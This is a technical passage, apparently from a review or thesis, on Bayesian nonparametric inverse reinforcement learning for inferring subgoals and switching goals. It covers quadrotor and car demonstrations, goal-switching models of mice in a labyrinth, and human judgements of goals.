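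In another recording, the person moved the quadrotor at random between the corners of a square, which produced many overlapping lines. BNIRL again found four subgoals, at the corners. This is harder than finding the corners of a single clean path, which a program could do by marking every sharp turn. Here, that program would produce a long list of turns and still need to group them into four places. Because the CRP ignores order, BNIRL can assign all visits to a corner to the same group, however far apart they are in time.

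The third manoeuvre was a flip. BNIRL found one subgoal at the bottom of the flip and one at the top, where the quadrotor is upside down. The real quadrotor used these two subgoals to perform the flip.

Sampling took about three seconds in each case, and the whole process from demonstration to flight took about ten seconds. *Collaborative goal and policy learning from human* objects that using Gibbs sampling to divide demonstrations takes thousands of samples, so it scales poorly. Michini's short recordings took far less time than this suggests. But each round of sampling goes through every recorded move, so the objection is stronger for hours of data.

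Carrying the quadrotor by hand is safe and requires no piloting skill. But a person can move it in ways that no quadrotor could fly, which would be a problem for a robot that copied the recorded velocities. With subgoals, the robot keeps only the corners and finds its own path between them.

The experiment doesn't show that the quadrotor learned to fly a manoeuvre, because an existing flight controller did the flying. In the flip, the two subgoal poses don't determine whether the quadrotor should keep turning after the top or roll back the way it came, so something else had to determine that. Michini judged from plots how well the paths matched, and didn't measure the error or compare the results with another method's.

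### Gaussian processes

Action comparison requires a suitable controller, which may not be available for a skidding car. For such cases, Michini developed Gaussian process subgoal reward learning (GPSRL), which, unlike action comparison, uses planning, but without a grid. His 2015 journal paper with three colleagues also covers GPSRL.

In a continuous space, an agent will almost never pass exactly through a given point, so the subgoal reward has to cover a neighbourhood rather than a single point. GPSRL uses a Gaussian process to spread the reward over that neighbourhood.

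A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Under it, the function's values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. A common choice, which Michini also uses, makes nearby values similar. In one dimension it is

k(x, x′) = v² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2λ²)),

where v sets how much the function varies and λ how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Suppose we have measured the function at points X, with results y and noise of variance σ². If the process has mean zero, its prediction at a new point x is a normal distribution with

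mean = k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(X, x).

Here K is the matrix of covariances between the measured points and I is the identity matrix.

GPSRL gives each subgoal its own Gaussian process with a single training point, the subgoal g, where the reward is r. Without noise, the formula for the mean then reduces to

R_g(x) = r exp(−(x − g)² / (2λ²)).

The reward is a smooth bump around the subgoal. With r = 1 and λ = 0.5 metres, it is 0.61 at half a metre from the subgoal and 0.14 at one metre. λ therefore determines how close a state must be to count as reaching the subgoal.

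Levine, Popović and Koltun also use Gaussian processes in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, but they learn one reward for the whole demonstration and let it be a complicated function of many features. GPSRL keeps each of its rewards as simple as a Gaussian process allows.

Gaussian processes can also store value functions compactly. On a grid of 40 by 40 cells, Michini replaced the table of 1,600 values with a Gaussian process that had 16 training points, and the average error was 3.5 per cent. With three points the error was 5.9 per cent, but he had placed these by hand on the three peaks of a function he already knew. The computation needed to fit the process grows with the cube of the number of training points.

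### How GPSRL works

GPSRL needs the recorded states and actions, and a model f(s, a) that predicts the next state. It goes through the demonstration and adds a state to the list of candidate subgoals only if that state is more than a distance ε from every candidate already on the list. A larger ε gives fewer candidates and less planning.

For each candidate, the program then approximates the optimal values with Gaussian process dynamic programming, which works like value iteration but does its calculations only at a set of support states. GPSRL takes these states from the demonstration. At each one, the program uses the model to predict where different actions lead, looks up the values of the resulting states in the current Gaussian process, and computes new values. It then fits the Gaussian process to the new values and repeats. The process estimates values between the support states by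 interpolation.

Finally, a Gibbs sampler with the usual CRP prior assigns the moves to subgoals. The likelihood is

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q̂(s, a | g)) / max_b exp(β Q̂(s, b | g)),

where Q̂ is the approximate Q-value. The program finds the maximum by trying actions spread evenly between the lowest and highest possible. The best action always scores 1, and any other scores exp(−β × loss), where the loss is how far its Q-value falls short of the best.

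Michini says that continuous actions require replacing the sum in the softmax with a maximum. The direct counterpart of a sum is an integral, which the program could have estimated from the same trial actions. With the maximum, the scores for a given subgoal no longer add up to one, which favours subgoals where the choice of action matters little.

Suppose an agent in the corridor steps to the right, with γ = 0.9, C = 1 and β = 1. A subgoal in the next cell gets a score of 1, but a subgoal 40 cells to the left still gets 0.97, because a step the wrong way makes almost no difference at that distance. The softmax turns these scores into 0.63 and 0.33, a ratio of almost two to one in favour of the right-hand subgoal. A larger β separates the scores better, so GPSRL depends even more on a good choice of β than BNIRL does.

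The planning is also reliable only near the demonstration, as with RTDP. Far from its training points, a Gaussian process with mean zero predicts a value of zero, so it assigns no value to a route through unfamiliar states, even if that route is a shortcut.

After sampling, GPSRL turns each subgoal into an option. The robot can start an option within ε of any state assigned to its subgoal. It then takes the action with the highest Q̂ until it is within ε of the subgoal. If the robot is within ε of states assigned to two subgoals, both options are available, and the definition doesn't specify which one it should choose.

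### Thirty seconds of driving

A person drove a radio-controlled car by joystick for 30 seconds. The drive included straight stretches, ordinary turns and drifting turns, in which the car slides sideways. Michini described the car's state by its forward speed, sideways speed, rate of turning and wheel speed, measured 100 times a second. The actions were the steering angle and the commanded wheel speed.

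This state doesn't include position, so a subgoal is a way of moving rather than a place. One example is sliding outwards at a certain speed while turning left, and the car reaches that subgoal by getting into that motion. GPSRL can therefore identify the same turn anywhere in the room, but it could not have inferred that the driver was heading for the door.

With β = 25 and η = 0.001, the sampler settled on six subgoals within about 200 rounds. Michini labelled them by hand as stopping, driving straight, turning left, turning right, drifting left and drifting right. With this η, a CRP produces an average of only 1.01 groups for 3,000 moves, so the other five came from the driving rather than the prior. Most of the groups also consisted of unbroken stretches of the recording, although the prior doesn't favour this.

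The car then carried out the learned options by itself. Michini shows three of the six, and their paths look much like the driver's, though there is again no measure of error. This is better evidence of learning than the quadrotor flights, since the car's policies came from GPSRL and not from a ready-made controller. However, GPSRL used a model of the car that included wheel slip, with parameters fitted to test data.

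Michini also recorded ten more 30-second drives, asking the driver to include the same kinds of manoeuvre. As he added these recordings, the number of subgoals, averaged over 25 trials, stayed within two standard deviations of six. So adding more data of the same kind did not keep increasing the number of subgoals. The small η helps because it makes stray groups improbable however long the recording is. The test doesn't show whether GPSRL would detect a seventh manoeuvre, since the driver wasn't supposed to make one.

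None of the tests with pedestrians, quadrotors or the car included a comparison with a competing method. Šošić and colleagues later made such a comparison with their robot arm, but on a surface divided into squares.

### What β does to the number of subgoals

To test how β affects the number of subgoals found, Michini recorded the car making right turns of three clearly different sizes, so the correct number was three. He ran 50 trials for each of many values of β, with 1,500 sampling rounds per trial. Below β = 10, GPSRL found a single subgoal. Between 10 and 60, the number it found was within two standard deviations of three, and above 60 it found more.

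With a small β, every deviation counts as a mistake, so one subgoal can account for the whole recording, while with a large β every wobble of the steering counts as intentional. Suppose there are 300 moves, and 100 of them fit a second subgoal better. Under the CRP with η = 0.001, putting those 100 in their own group is e¹⁹⁹ times less probable than keeping all 300 together. It also increases the likelihood by a factor of e^(βL), where L is the total loss in Q-value that the second subgoal removes. Two groups therefore become more probable than one when βL exceeds 199, or slightly more because the new group also has to draw its subgoal from the list. This happens at a β of about 25 if L is 8, or about 50 if the turns are more alike and L is only 4.

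Doubling the length of the recording roughly doubles both L and the exponent of the prior, so the threshold hardly changes. This helps explain why the number of subgoals stayed steady as the driving data grew. It also means that more data of the same kind will not correct a badly chosen β.

Michini suggests using this dependence to measure skill. A driver makes the same turn many times, and the experimenter raises β until GPSRL consistently finds more than one subgoal. A good driver makes nearly identical turns, so this happens only at a high β. If the driver who made the three turns had been trying to repeat a single turn, this would have happened at β = 10.

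The idea works only if we know from a source other than the recording how many manoeuvres the driver intended. The recording fits both a precise driver with three intentions and a sloppy one with a single intention, and the value of β determines which interpretation the method gives. The measure can also compare demonstrators only on the same task with the same reward, because β has no fixed scale. The thesis presents the method as a way to compare demonstrators, but its only worked example is this hypothetical reading of one recording.

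### Subgoals in robot demonstrations since 2025

Much recent work on robots starts from video, where the state is a picture and there is often no model of how actions change it. *Universal Visual Decomposer* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides such recordings without planning. A network trained earlier on other images converts each frame into a list of numbers, and the program places a subgoal where these numbers shift from one phase to another.

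*RDD* (2025) calls this the state of the art but objects that the rule for finding the shifts is a heuristic. The resulting pieces may not match the short tasks a robot has learned to carry out. RDD therefore uses dynamic programming to find the division whose pieces most resemble the robot's training examples. This should make the pieces easier to execute. But the division then depends on the robot's training as well as the demonstrator, so two robots could derive different subgoals from the same video.

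Other systems divide demonstrations into subtasks using a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. *Annotation-Free One-Shot Imitation Learning for Multi-Step Manipulation Tasks* (2025) gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro one frame per second of a single demonstration, along with the gripper's width and speed. The model returns the start and end of each subtask with a short description, then picks a key frame for each.

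*Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) uses the same model but reports poor results when the model divides a demonstration into subtasks in a single step. The model does better when it first lists the subtasks, using the instruction and the opening frame, and then finds them in the video. For "place bowl in the top drawer", the list should have three entries if the drawer is closed and two if it is open. This method divided 82 tasks into 146 subtasks. The model has prior knowledge of drawers that BNIRL lacks, but it bases its list on what the task normally requires, before processing the rest of the video to find what the demonstrator did.

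BNIRL infers the number of parts, but some recent methods again take it as an input. In *VADF* (2026), the prompt specifies how many stages the vision-language model should name. *SparTa* (2026) lets the number vary and compares it with human labels. It divides demonstrations successfully 85 per cent of the time on average, but tends to find about 20 per cent too many events. The excess is larger in a data set with many failed or accidental movements, which BNIRL also tends to put in groups of their own.

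The form of a subgoal has also changed. In *π0.7* (2026), a subgoal is a set of pictures, one per camera, of how the scene should look soon. During training, these are the last frames of each segment. When the robot is working, another model generates them. A picture can show how to hold the handle of a fridge, which the instruction "open the fridge door" leaves out. It also shows many irrelevant details, such as other objects on the counter.

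As described, these procedures produce one division of each demonstration, without a posterior over the alternatives. Asking a vision-language model for a division twenty times and counting the answers would measure how much its answers vary, which need not match how strongly the video supports each division.

Willibald and Lee stay much closer to BNIRL, keeping the CRP prior and the Gibbs sampler. Their method groups moves by measured forces and other features as well as by subgoal. It learns tasks that involve pushing and gripping from as few as three demonstrations. Willibald and Lee argue that large pretrained models do badly at such tasks because recordings of contact forces are scarce.

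Willibald and Lee also replace the likelihood. BNIRL assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally after the current move. Willibald and Lee instead score the whole recorded path from that move to the candidate subgoal, dividing its value by the value of the best path. If moves always succeed and the only reward comes on arrival, the score is γ^k, where k is the number of steps beyond the shortest path. With γ = 0.9, a path with five extra steps scores 0.59. The score doesn't depend on the size of the reward, and an optimal path scores 1 at any distance. The probability of a move is exp(β × score), normalised over the candidate subgoals instead of over the actions.

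However, their formula for redrawing a subgoal still has the misprint from the 2012 paper, a sum in place of the product.

The sampler approximates a posterior, but the robot receives only the most probable answer. Each subgoal has a region, defined by a normal distribution fitted to the places where the different demonstrations reached it, and the robot moves on to the next skill once it is inside. The region's size reflects how much the end points varied between demonstrations, not the probability that the subgoal is right, so three demonstrations that all pause at the same irrelevant spot could produce a small region there.

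## Demonstrators whose goals switch

ddBNIRL-T, the 2018 model that divides a recording by time, gives a robot a policy for each phase but no way to tell which phase comes next. Switching models fill this gap. They give every move a hidden label for the active goal and learn how likely each label is to follow another.

A set of demonstrations can involve several goals for different reasons. The demonstrations may come from people who want different things, such as commuters going to different offices. One person may work through a task in stages, as on the round trip through the nine-cell room. Or one animal may alternate between goals, such as drinking and resting.

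A table of transition probabilities can describe all of these cases. Let q_jk be the probability that a demonstrator who has goal j on one move has goal k on the next. If the demonstrator never changes goals, q_jj is 1 for every goal j. In a task with fixed stages, the demonstrator can only keep the current goal or go on to the next one, so all other entries are zero. If the demonstrator can switch back and forth between goals, any entry may be positive.

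### One label for each demonstration

If demonstrators don't switch goals, each demonstration needs only one label, the reward function that produced it. Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2011) found these labels with expectation-maximisation (EM). EM starts with guesses for K reward functions. It computes the probability that each demonstration came from each reward function, then re-estimates every reward function with the demonstrations weighted by these probabilities. It repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015) later generalised this method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*.

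Using one label for a whole demonstration lets weak evidence add up. If every move has a probability of 0.5 under one reward and 0.4 under another, a single move hardly distinguishes them. After 20 such moves, the first reward is 87 times as probable as the second, assuming equal priors.

EM requires K to be set in advance. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, instead infer K from the data with a Dirichlet process mixture. In the CRP, each customer is a whole demonstration and each table has its own reward function. Their sampler uses the gradient of the posterior to find better reward functions faster.

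According to *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), such a model needs more computation as the number of demonstrations or clusters grows. The paper's version spreads the demonstrations over several processors, which makes it up to 4.79 times as fast, but merging the processors' results loses some accuracy.

Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, say that one reward may not explain human behaviour because a data set may combine many users and because people may be inconsistent. Clustering can handle differences between recordings, but it gives a whole trip one label even if the driver changes plans on the way.

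### One label for each move

In a switching model, z_t is the label of move t, and label k has its own reward function R_k. The labels and actions have the joint probability

P(z, a | s) = P(z₁) × ∏_{t≥2} q_{z_{t−1} z_t} × ∏_t π(a_t | s_t, R_{z_t}).

The last factor is the softmax likelihood, as in BNIRL, but here each label depends on the one before it.

A recording of 500 moves with three labels has more than 10²³⁸ possible sequences of labels. The program doesn't have to go through them, because it can add up their probabilities one move at a time. Let F_t(k) be the total probability of the first t actions together with all label sequences that end in k. Then

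F_t(k) = π(a_t | s_t, R_k) × Σ_j F_{t−1}(j) q_jk.

Each move takes K² multiplications inside the sums, so the whole recording takes about 4,500. A similar pass backwards from the end adds evidence from later moves. Together, the two passes give the probability of each label at each moment.

A corridor with goal A at the right end and goal B at the left end illustrates what the transition probabilities do. The demonstrator steps towards the active goal with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. The demonstrator takes five steps right, one left, five right and then ten left. The single step left could be a mistake or a brief change of goal.

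Suppose a sampler has assigned all the other moves correctly and now has to label the stray one. The switching model keeps a goal with probability 0.95 and changes it with probability 0.05. The CRP has η = 1 and can also open a new group, with a weight of 0.5:

| Prior | Weight for A | Weight for B | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 0.76 |
| Switching model | 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.18 | 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.002 | 0.01 |

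The CRP usually assigns the stray step to B, since B explains it four times as well and has just as many moves. In the switching model, assigning the step to B would require two changes of goal within two moves, so a mistake is 90 times as probable.

Each additional step left in the middle of the walk makes a change of goal four times as probable relative to a series of mistakes. After four such steps in a row, mistakes are still slightly more probable, but after five, a deliberate detour towards B is 2.8 times as probable. So the same setting that treats one stray step as a mistake would also treat a deliberate detour of four steps as a series of mistakes.

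### Leaving the number of labels open

Using a separate CRP for each row of the table of transition probabilities would give every goal its own list of possible successors. A goal first reached from A would not be on B's list, so the demonstrator could never switch to it from B. A hierarchical Dirichlet process solves this by drawing one shared list of goals with weights w_k, then giving each goal its own transition probabilities, which vary around these weights.

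The "sticky" version adds a bonus h for keeping the current goal. On average, the transition probabilities are then

q_jk = c·w_k / (c + h) for k ≠ j, and q_jj = (c·w_j + h) / (c + h),

where c determines how closely each row follows the shared weights. Suppose three goals have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, which leaves 0.05 for goals that have not occurred yet. With c = 1 and h = 9, a demonstrator with the first goal keeps it with probability 0.95, changes to one of the other two with probability 0.03 or 0.015, and takes up a new goal with probability 0.005. Without the bonus, the probability of keeping the first goal would be only 0.5 per move.

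Surana and Srivastava (2014) used this prior for inverse reinforcement learning in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Switched Markov Decision Processes*. In their model, complex behaviour consists of simpler behaviours, each with its own Markov decision process. They sampled from the posterior and used the model to learn, predict and classify the behaviour of agents in a simulated surveillance scenario.

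Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, credit this model with fixing a known fault of Dirichlet process mixtures, which often create redundant labels and switch rapidly among them. But they object that Bayesian inference may be intractable even for problems of moderate size. Much of the computation goes into searching for an arbitrary reward for each label. With BNIRL's fixed list of subgoals, a program could do all the planning beforehand, and the transition probabilities would add little work. A model can combine the sticky prior with the subgoal reward, which would give it both persistent goals and a short list of places.

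Ranchod and colleagues (2015) proposed another open-ended model, nonparametric Bayesian reward segmentation. *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation* (2020) explains that the labels stand for skills and that a beta process gives each skill a probability of appearing in a demonstration. Demonstrations can share some skills without all having the same ones. For example, opening a drawer might appear in nine out of ten demonstrations and pouring in only two.

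The sampler draws the sequence of skills in each demonstration and sometimes proposes adding or removing a skill. To learn a skill's reward function, the program collects all the stretches labeled with that skill and runs maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on them. It then uses the Q-values from that reward function to score the moves in the next round. Every additional skill therefore adds another inverse reinforcement learning problem.

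### Changing goals in particular places

With a single table of transition probabilities, a change of goal is equally likely in every state. Nguyen and colleagues let the probabilities depend on the state, since a driver, for example, may change route at a toll gate but has no reason to do so a kilometre earlier. They describe each state by a few features that might influence switching, and learn a weight for each feature. The weights also give transition probabilities for states the demonstrator never visited.

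The researchers tested this on a five-by-five grid, where the demonstrator headed for a destination but sometimes turned back at a barrier. The true probability of giving up at a barrier was 0.269. When they removed every demonstration that passed through one of the barrier cells, the model's estimate for that cell was still very close to the truth, because it had learned about barriers elsewhere.

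The researchers' real data came from 59 taxis in Singapore that drove between the same two points on a network of 193 road segments. With two rewards, the model found one for driving straight to the destination and one for a detour along certain roads. When they allowed a third, it resembled one of the others. Clustering whole trips with two rewards missed the detour and found two versions of the direct route.

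The model with switching also had the higher likelihood, but the score covered all 59 trips, including those the model had learned from. It was compared with the same model with switching turned off, so the full model can hardly do worse on its own training data. The version without switching also did worse on the simulated grids, where most of the scored demonstrations could be new to the model.

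The taxi's speed was the feature that influenced switching. Drivers on the detour tended to stay on it when driving slowly and to switch to the direct route when driving fast. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who goes slowly up a slip road and changes goals on the flat road after it. The goal label could just reflect the type of road, because the road affects speed whatever the driver intends.

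Each round of EM requires planning for every reward, which takes longer on a larger map. Updating the transitions takes work proportional to K², the number of moves and the number of states. EM can also settle on a poor solution, so the researchers started it from 20 random guesses and kept the best result. They fixed the number of rewards in advance and left removing that restriction to future work.

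The model treats switching as separate from planning, so, like BNIRL, it computes a policy without accounting for later goals. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a robot often can't do better, because it learns about a barrier or a traffic jam only when it gets there.

### What learned transitions add to a division by time

A robot with a switching model can track a demonstrator's current goal. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to goal A and 0.1 to goal B. If the demonstrator has a 0.95 probability of keeping either goal from one move to the next, the probability of A on the next move is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.86. The robot then updates this figure when it sees the next action.

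A label can also recur, so if a demonstrator visits a sink three times, all three visits can help determine the same reward, and the robot can use the resulting skill wherever it needs the sink. ddBNIRL-T can also group visits that are far apart in time, but this is unlikely unless the offset κ is large enough.

A drawback of a switching model is that it needs to observe enough changes of goal to estimate their probabilities. One run of the round trip through the nine-cell room has four goals and includes only three of the twelve possible changes between them. EM would set the probability of the other nine to zero, so a robot using the resulting table could never return to an earlier stage after dropping something. The sticky prior avoids zeros, but the probabilities of unobserved changes then come from the prior rather than the demonstrations.

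A constant probability of switching also implies an odd distribution of stage lengths. If a demonstrator keeps the same goal with probability 0.95 at each move, a stage lasts 20 moves on average, but its most probable length is one move. People usually change goals when they reach the current one. Transition probabilities that depend on the state can represent this, but with three goals and 127 places, the model needs 762 separate probabilities unless it computes them from features that the places share.

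ddBNIRL-T copes better with gaps in a recording, since two moves on either side of a long pause are less likely to share a goal. An ordinary switching model counts moves and treats the pause like any other step.

Šošić and colleagues did not compare their models with a switching model, so we can't tell from the published tests which approach divides demonstrations more accurately. The temporal model has an advantage for a single recording of a task because it doesn't require transition probabilities. Those probabilities are more useful for a robot that must respond to a person in real time.

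### Two methods called SWIRL

Krishnan and colleagues developed sequential windowed inverse reinforcement learning (SWIRL) for robots. It treats a long task as a sequence of stages, each with its own reward, so it suits the round trip better than an animal that switches back and forth between goals. According to *Show me what you want* (2023), robots used it to learn parallel parking and surgical cutting along a line. The learned policies tolerated disturbances such as a different starting position.

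The other SWIRL stands for *switching* inverse reinforcement learning. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* to study animals, whose goals can recur in any order. It belongs to a line of work that has mostly used the same recordings of mice.

### Thirsty mice in a labyrinth

Rosenberg and colleagues (2021) let two groups of ten mice move freely through a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth has 127 places where a mouse can stay, turn left or right, or go back. One group had been short of water beforehand and could drink from a port at one of the dead ends, at most once every 90 seconds.

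Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, analysed these recordings without switching. They assumed that a mouse's reward at time t is a weighted sum of a few fixed maps:

R_t(s) = Σ_k w_k(t) u_k(s).

Each map u_k gives a reward for every place, and its weight w_k(t) changes slightly from one moment to the next. As the mouse drinks, the weight of a water map can fall while the weight of a home map rises. For a grid of 25 cells and 50 time steps, using two maps reduces the number of unknowns from 1,250 to 150. For the thirsty mice, the method found one map with a reward at the water port and another with a reward at the entrance.

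An agent whose goals change gradually can behave differently from one whose goals change suddenly. Halfway along a corridor with equal rewards at both ends, an agent that weighs both rewards together has no reason to prefer either direction, while an agent that switches goals walks purposefully to one end.

Zhu and colleagues assume that a demonstrator's goals change suddenly. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), gives each intention its own reward and uses EM to learn a single table of probabilities for switching between intentions. It finds each reward by solving a set of linear equations instead of running a search that has to re-plan at every step. One version works without a model of how actions change the state.

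The researchers used 200 recordings of the thirsty mice and 207 of the others, and held out a fifth of each set for testing. HIQL predicted the held-out moves better than the method with smoothly changing weights for both groups. The thirsty mice had one intention that led to the water, which the researchers called "thirsty", and another that led to the entrance, which they called "tired". For the other mice, they found "exploring" and "tired".

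Zhu and colleagues conclude that animals probably change their goals in steps rather than gradually. But on a simulated grid, HIQL also predicted better than the other method when both had only one reward and neither could represent a change in goals. They attribute this to HIQL's more accurate way of finding rewards. This advantage may also explain part of the result for the mice, so a fair test of sudden against gradual change would use the same solver for both methods.

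A demonstrator's goals may also change gradually instead of switching. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) combines reusable patterns of behaviour with weights that vary over time, and applies them to mice in a maze and to freely moving mice. The method can model continuous movement, but the step that recovers a reward is tractable only for discrete states.

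HIQL has also been useful where the goals are not places. Nine mice had to choose between two waterspouts, only one of which gave water, and the correct side changed after they had chosen well for a while. Zhu and colleagues defined the state as the last three choices and their outcomes. Models with two and three intentions both fitted the 64 sessions reasonably well, and the researchers chose three because the result was easier to interpret biologically.

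Under "exploitation", a mouse stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't. It chose correctly 86 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent when "disengaged" and 56 per cent under "exploration". Some of this difference follows from the method, since the model infers the intention partly from the same choices, and exploitation is by definition the best strategy for the task. Exploration appeared mainly just after the correct side had changed and lasted only a few trials, which is more informative than the difference in accuracy.

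### Rewards that depend on the past

A mouse that has just drunk has to wait for more water, so the value of the water port depends on where the mouse has been. Ke and colleagues account for this history by making the probability of switching goals depend on the mouse's current location, and by allowing the reward to depend on its previous locations as well as the current one.

The thirsty mice's recordings were divided into 238 sequences of 500 steps, whereas earlier analyses had used selected runs of about 20 steps. The version of SWIRL with both kinds of history predicted held-out moves better than versions with one kind or neither. It found three goals, "water", "home" and "explore". Under "explore", leaving the water port had a reward of 1.0 and staying there had a reward of 0.4.

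The researchers didn't give SWIRL the location of the port or the entrance, yet its "water" stretches consistently ended near a visit to the port. The simpler versions switched more often and labelled some stretches "water" although the mouse never reached any. This supports SWIRL's longer stretches, but the researchers compared it only with reduced versions of itself. Two of those versions stood in for HIQL and the model of Nguyen and colleagues, and the researchers did not run the original programs in the main tests.

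The better predictions also have a less interesting explanation. The mouse's previous place in the labyrinth indicates which way it is facing, which its current place alone doesn't. If mice tend to keep walking forwards, knowing the previous place improves the prediction even if their rewards don't depend on history.

Ke and colleagues also studied 159 recordings of mice in an empty arena, where the states were types of behaviour such as sniffing and grooming. They found five goals, but a reward that depended on the previous state made the predictions worse. They suggest that the mice's behaviour depends only on the present. But they also say that merging repeated behaviours distorted the time between states. If that distortion caused the result, the result is weak evidence about the mice.

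The arena recordings include measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical related to reward, which the model did not use. The correlation between inferred reward and dopamine ranged from 0.04 to 0.48 across the five goals, averaging 0.27. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses a probability distribution for each reward, reports a correlation of about 0.3 on data from the same experiment. Both results suggest that the inferred rewards are somewhat related to brain activity, but they give no clear reason to prefer a model with switching goals.

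*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) inferred history-dependent rewards from behaviour a few months before Ke and colleagues, who describe their model as the first in inverse reinforcement learning to have such rewards. Topper and colleagues use a reward machine, a small set of internal states that records progress through a task. For the round trip, it could record which corner comes next. Their method searches for the reward machine along with the reward, so nobody has to add it by hand.

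In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) criticise using all combinations of the last two places as states, because this turns 127 places into 16,129 states. The objection is weaker for this labyrinth because a mouse has at most four choices in each place, so at most 508 of these combinations can occur. But the number still multiplies with every additional step of memory, which makes it impractical to include fatigue that builds up over an hour.

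Their method, PRISM, instead uses a small recurrent neural network that reads the recording one step at a time, keeps a summary of what has happened so far, and outputs a weight for each intention. They tested it on a simulated agent that became more likely to give up each time it ran into a barrier. The intentions PRISM inferred followed this growing frustration, but its predictions were only slightly better than those of HIQL, which does not track how many barriers the agent has hit.

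On the 238 labyrinth sequences, the average log-likelihood of held-out moves was −0.65 for PRISM and −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are natural logarithms per move, the typical probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48. One round of EM took 1.92 seconds, and the whole analysis took about five minutes on a laptop's graphics processor. Sheng and colleagues emphasise that the work needed to compute the label probabilities is proportional to K instead of K². The saving hardly matters here, because this step took only 0.03 seconds per round.

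The comparison with SWIRL may also be unfair. In the labyrinth, PRISM's network takes both the current place and the current action as input when it assigns weights to the intentions, and the model then uses those weights to compute the probability of that same action. If a mouse turns left or right at random, and the model has one intention that always goes left and another that always goes right, the network can put all the weight on the intention that matches the action. The model then gives each move a probability of 1 when the correct prediction is 0.5. If the published scores use these weights, they are too high. Sheng and colleagues' penalty on rapid switching would reduce this effect in the labyrinth but probably not remove it.

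### How many goals does a mouse have?

These methods give different numbers of goals for the same thirsty mice:

| Analysis | Recordings | Goals | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | about 200 | 2 | held-out fit |
| Zhu and colleagues | 200 | 2 | fit with a penalty for extra parameters |
| Ke and colleagues | 238, longer | 3 | best fit among 2 to 5 |
| Sheng and colleagues | 238, longer | 3 | known events, smaller gains beyond 3, comparison with SWIRL |

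The third goal, exploration, appeared when the researchers stopped selecting short, similar runs, so the number of goals found depends on which parts of the recording they analyse. In PRISM, the held-out fit kept improving up to six intentions, the largest number tested, so fit alone would not have led to choosing three.

The same problem was worse when Sheng and colleagues applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm remotely. They converted the camera images into 2,048 discrete states and the movements into 32 actions. The log-likelihood rose from −1.81 with two intentions to −0.82 with six, without levelling off. They chose four intentions, which they could recognise as approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. With five or more, the additional intentions covered brief gripper movements that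 were hard to interpret.

An open-ended prior would not necessarily have produced four either, since the number depends on settings such as the bonus for keeping a goal. Zhu and colleagues see a fixed number as an advantage because it lets researchers choose how finely to distinguish intentions. That is reasonable for describing a mouse's behavior to other biologists, but a robot that learns new tasks without supervision has nobody to make that choice, so nonparametric models are still useful there.

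## What a chain of waypoints leaves out of an intention

Researchers can model a mouse with three goals, partly because three are easy to interpret, without claiming that the mouse has exactly three. Michini and How go further, suggesting that their subgoals can be used to find out which states are important to the demonstrator and which are "just transitory". A robot that repeats a task in an unchanged room doesn't need this distinction, but if something changes, the right response depends on why the demonstrator went where they did.

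A chain of waypoints describes an intention only if four things are true:

- The behaviour consists of stretches, each directed at a goal.
- The goal of each stretch is a state, or a set of states with the same features.
- The demonstrator wants to be in the inferred states, and doesn't merely pass through them.
- The order of the visits is part of the intention.

### Stretches with a goal

People readily divide movement into goal-directed stretches. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people animations of an "alien" moving across a 17-by-9 grid towards one of three marked places. A wall, sometimes with a gap, stood in the way. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. In a second experiment, 16 participants saw the whole path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier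 point.

The researchers compared the average ratings with the predictions of four models. These are the correlations:

| Model | During the movement | Looking back |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Fixed final goal, at most one subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Goal that can change after any move | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Most recent move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The model with changing goals fitted best in both experiments. The rule that uses only the most recent move fitted almost as well because most paths pointed clearly at one place. It failed when the alien walked round the end of the wall instead of through the gap, which was the shorter way to B. People then rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even while the latest moves fitted both equally well, because they took into account the route the alien could have chosen earlier.

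These results support the assumption in ddBNIRL-T and the switching models that goals persist and occasionally change. The subgoal model keeps the final goal fixed, so its output is the same for every point on a path, whatever subgoal it infers on the way. Its low score in the second experiment is therefore not evidence against subgoals. Baker and colleagues expected more complex goals to matter in other situations.

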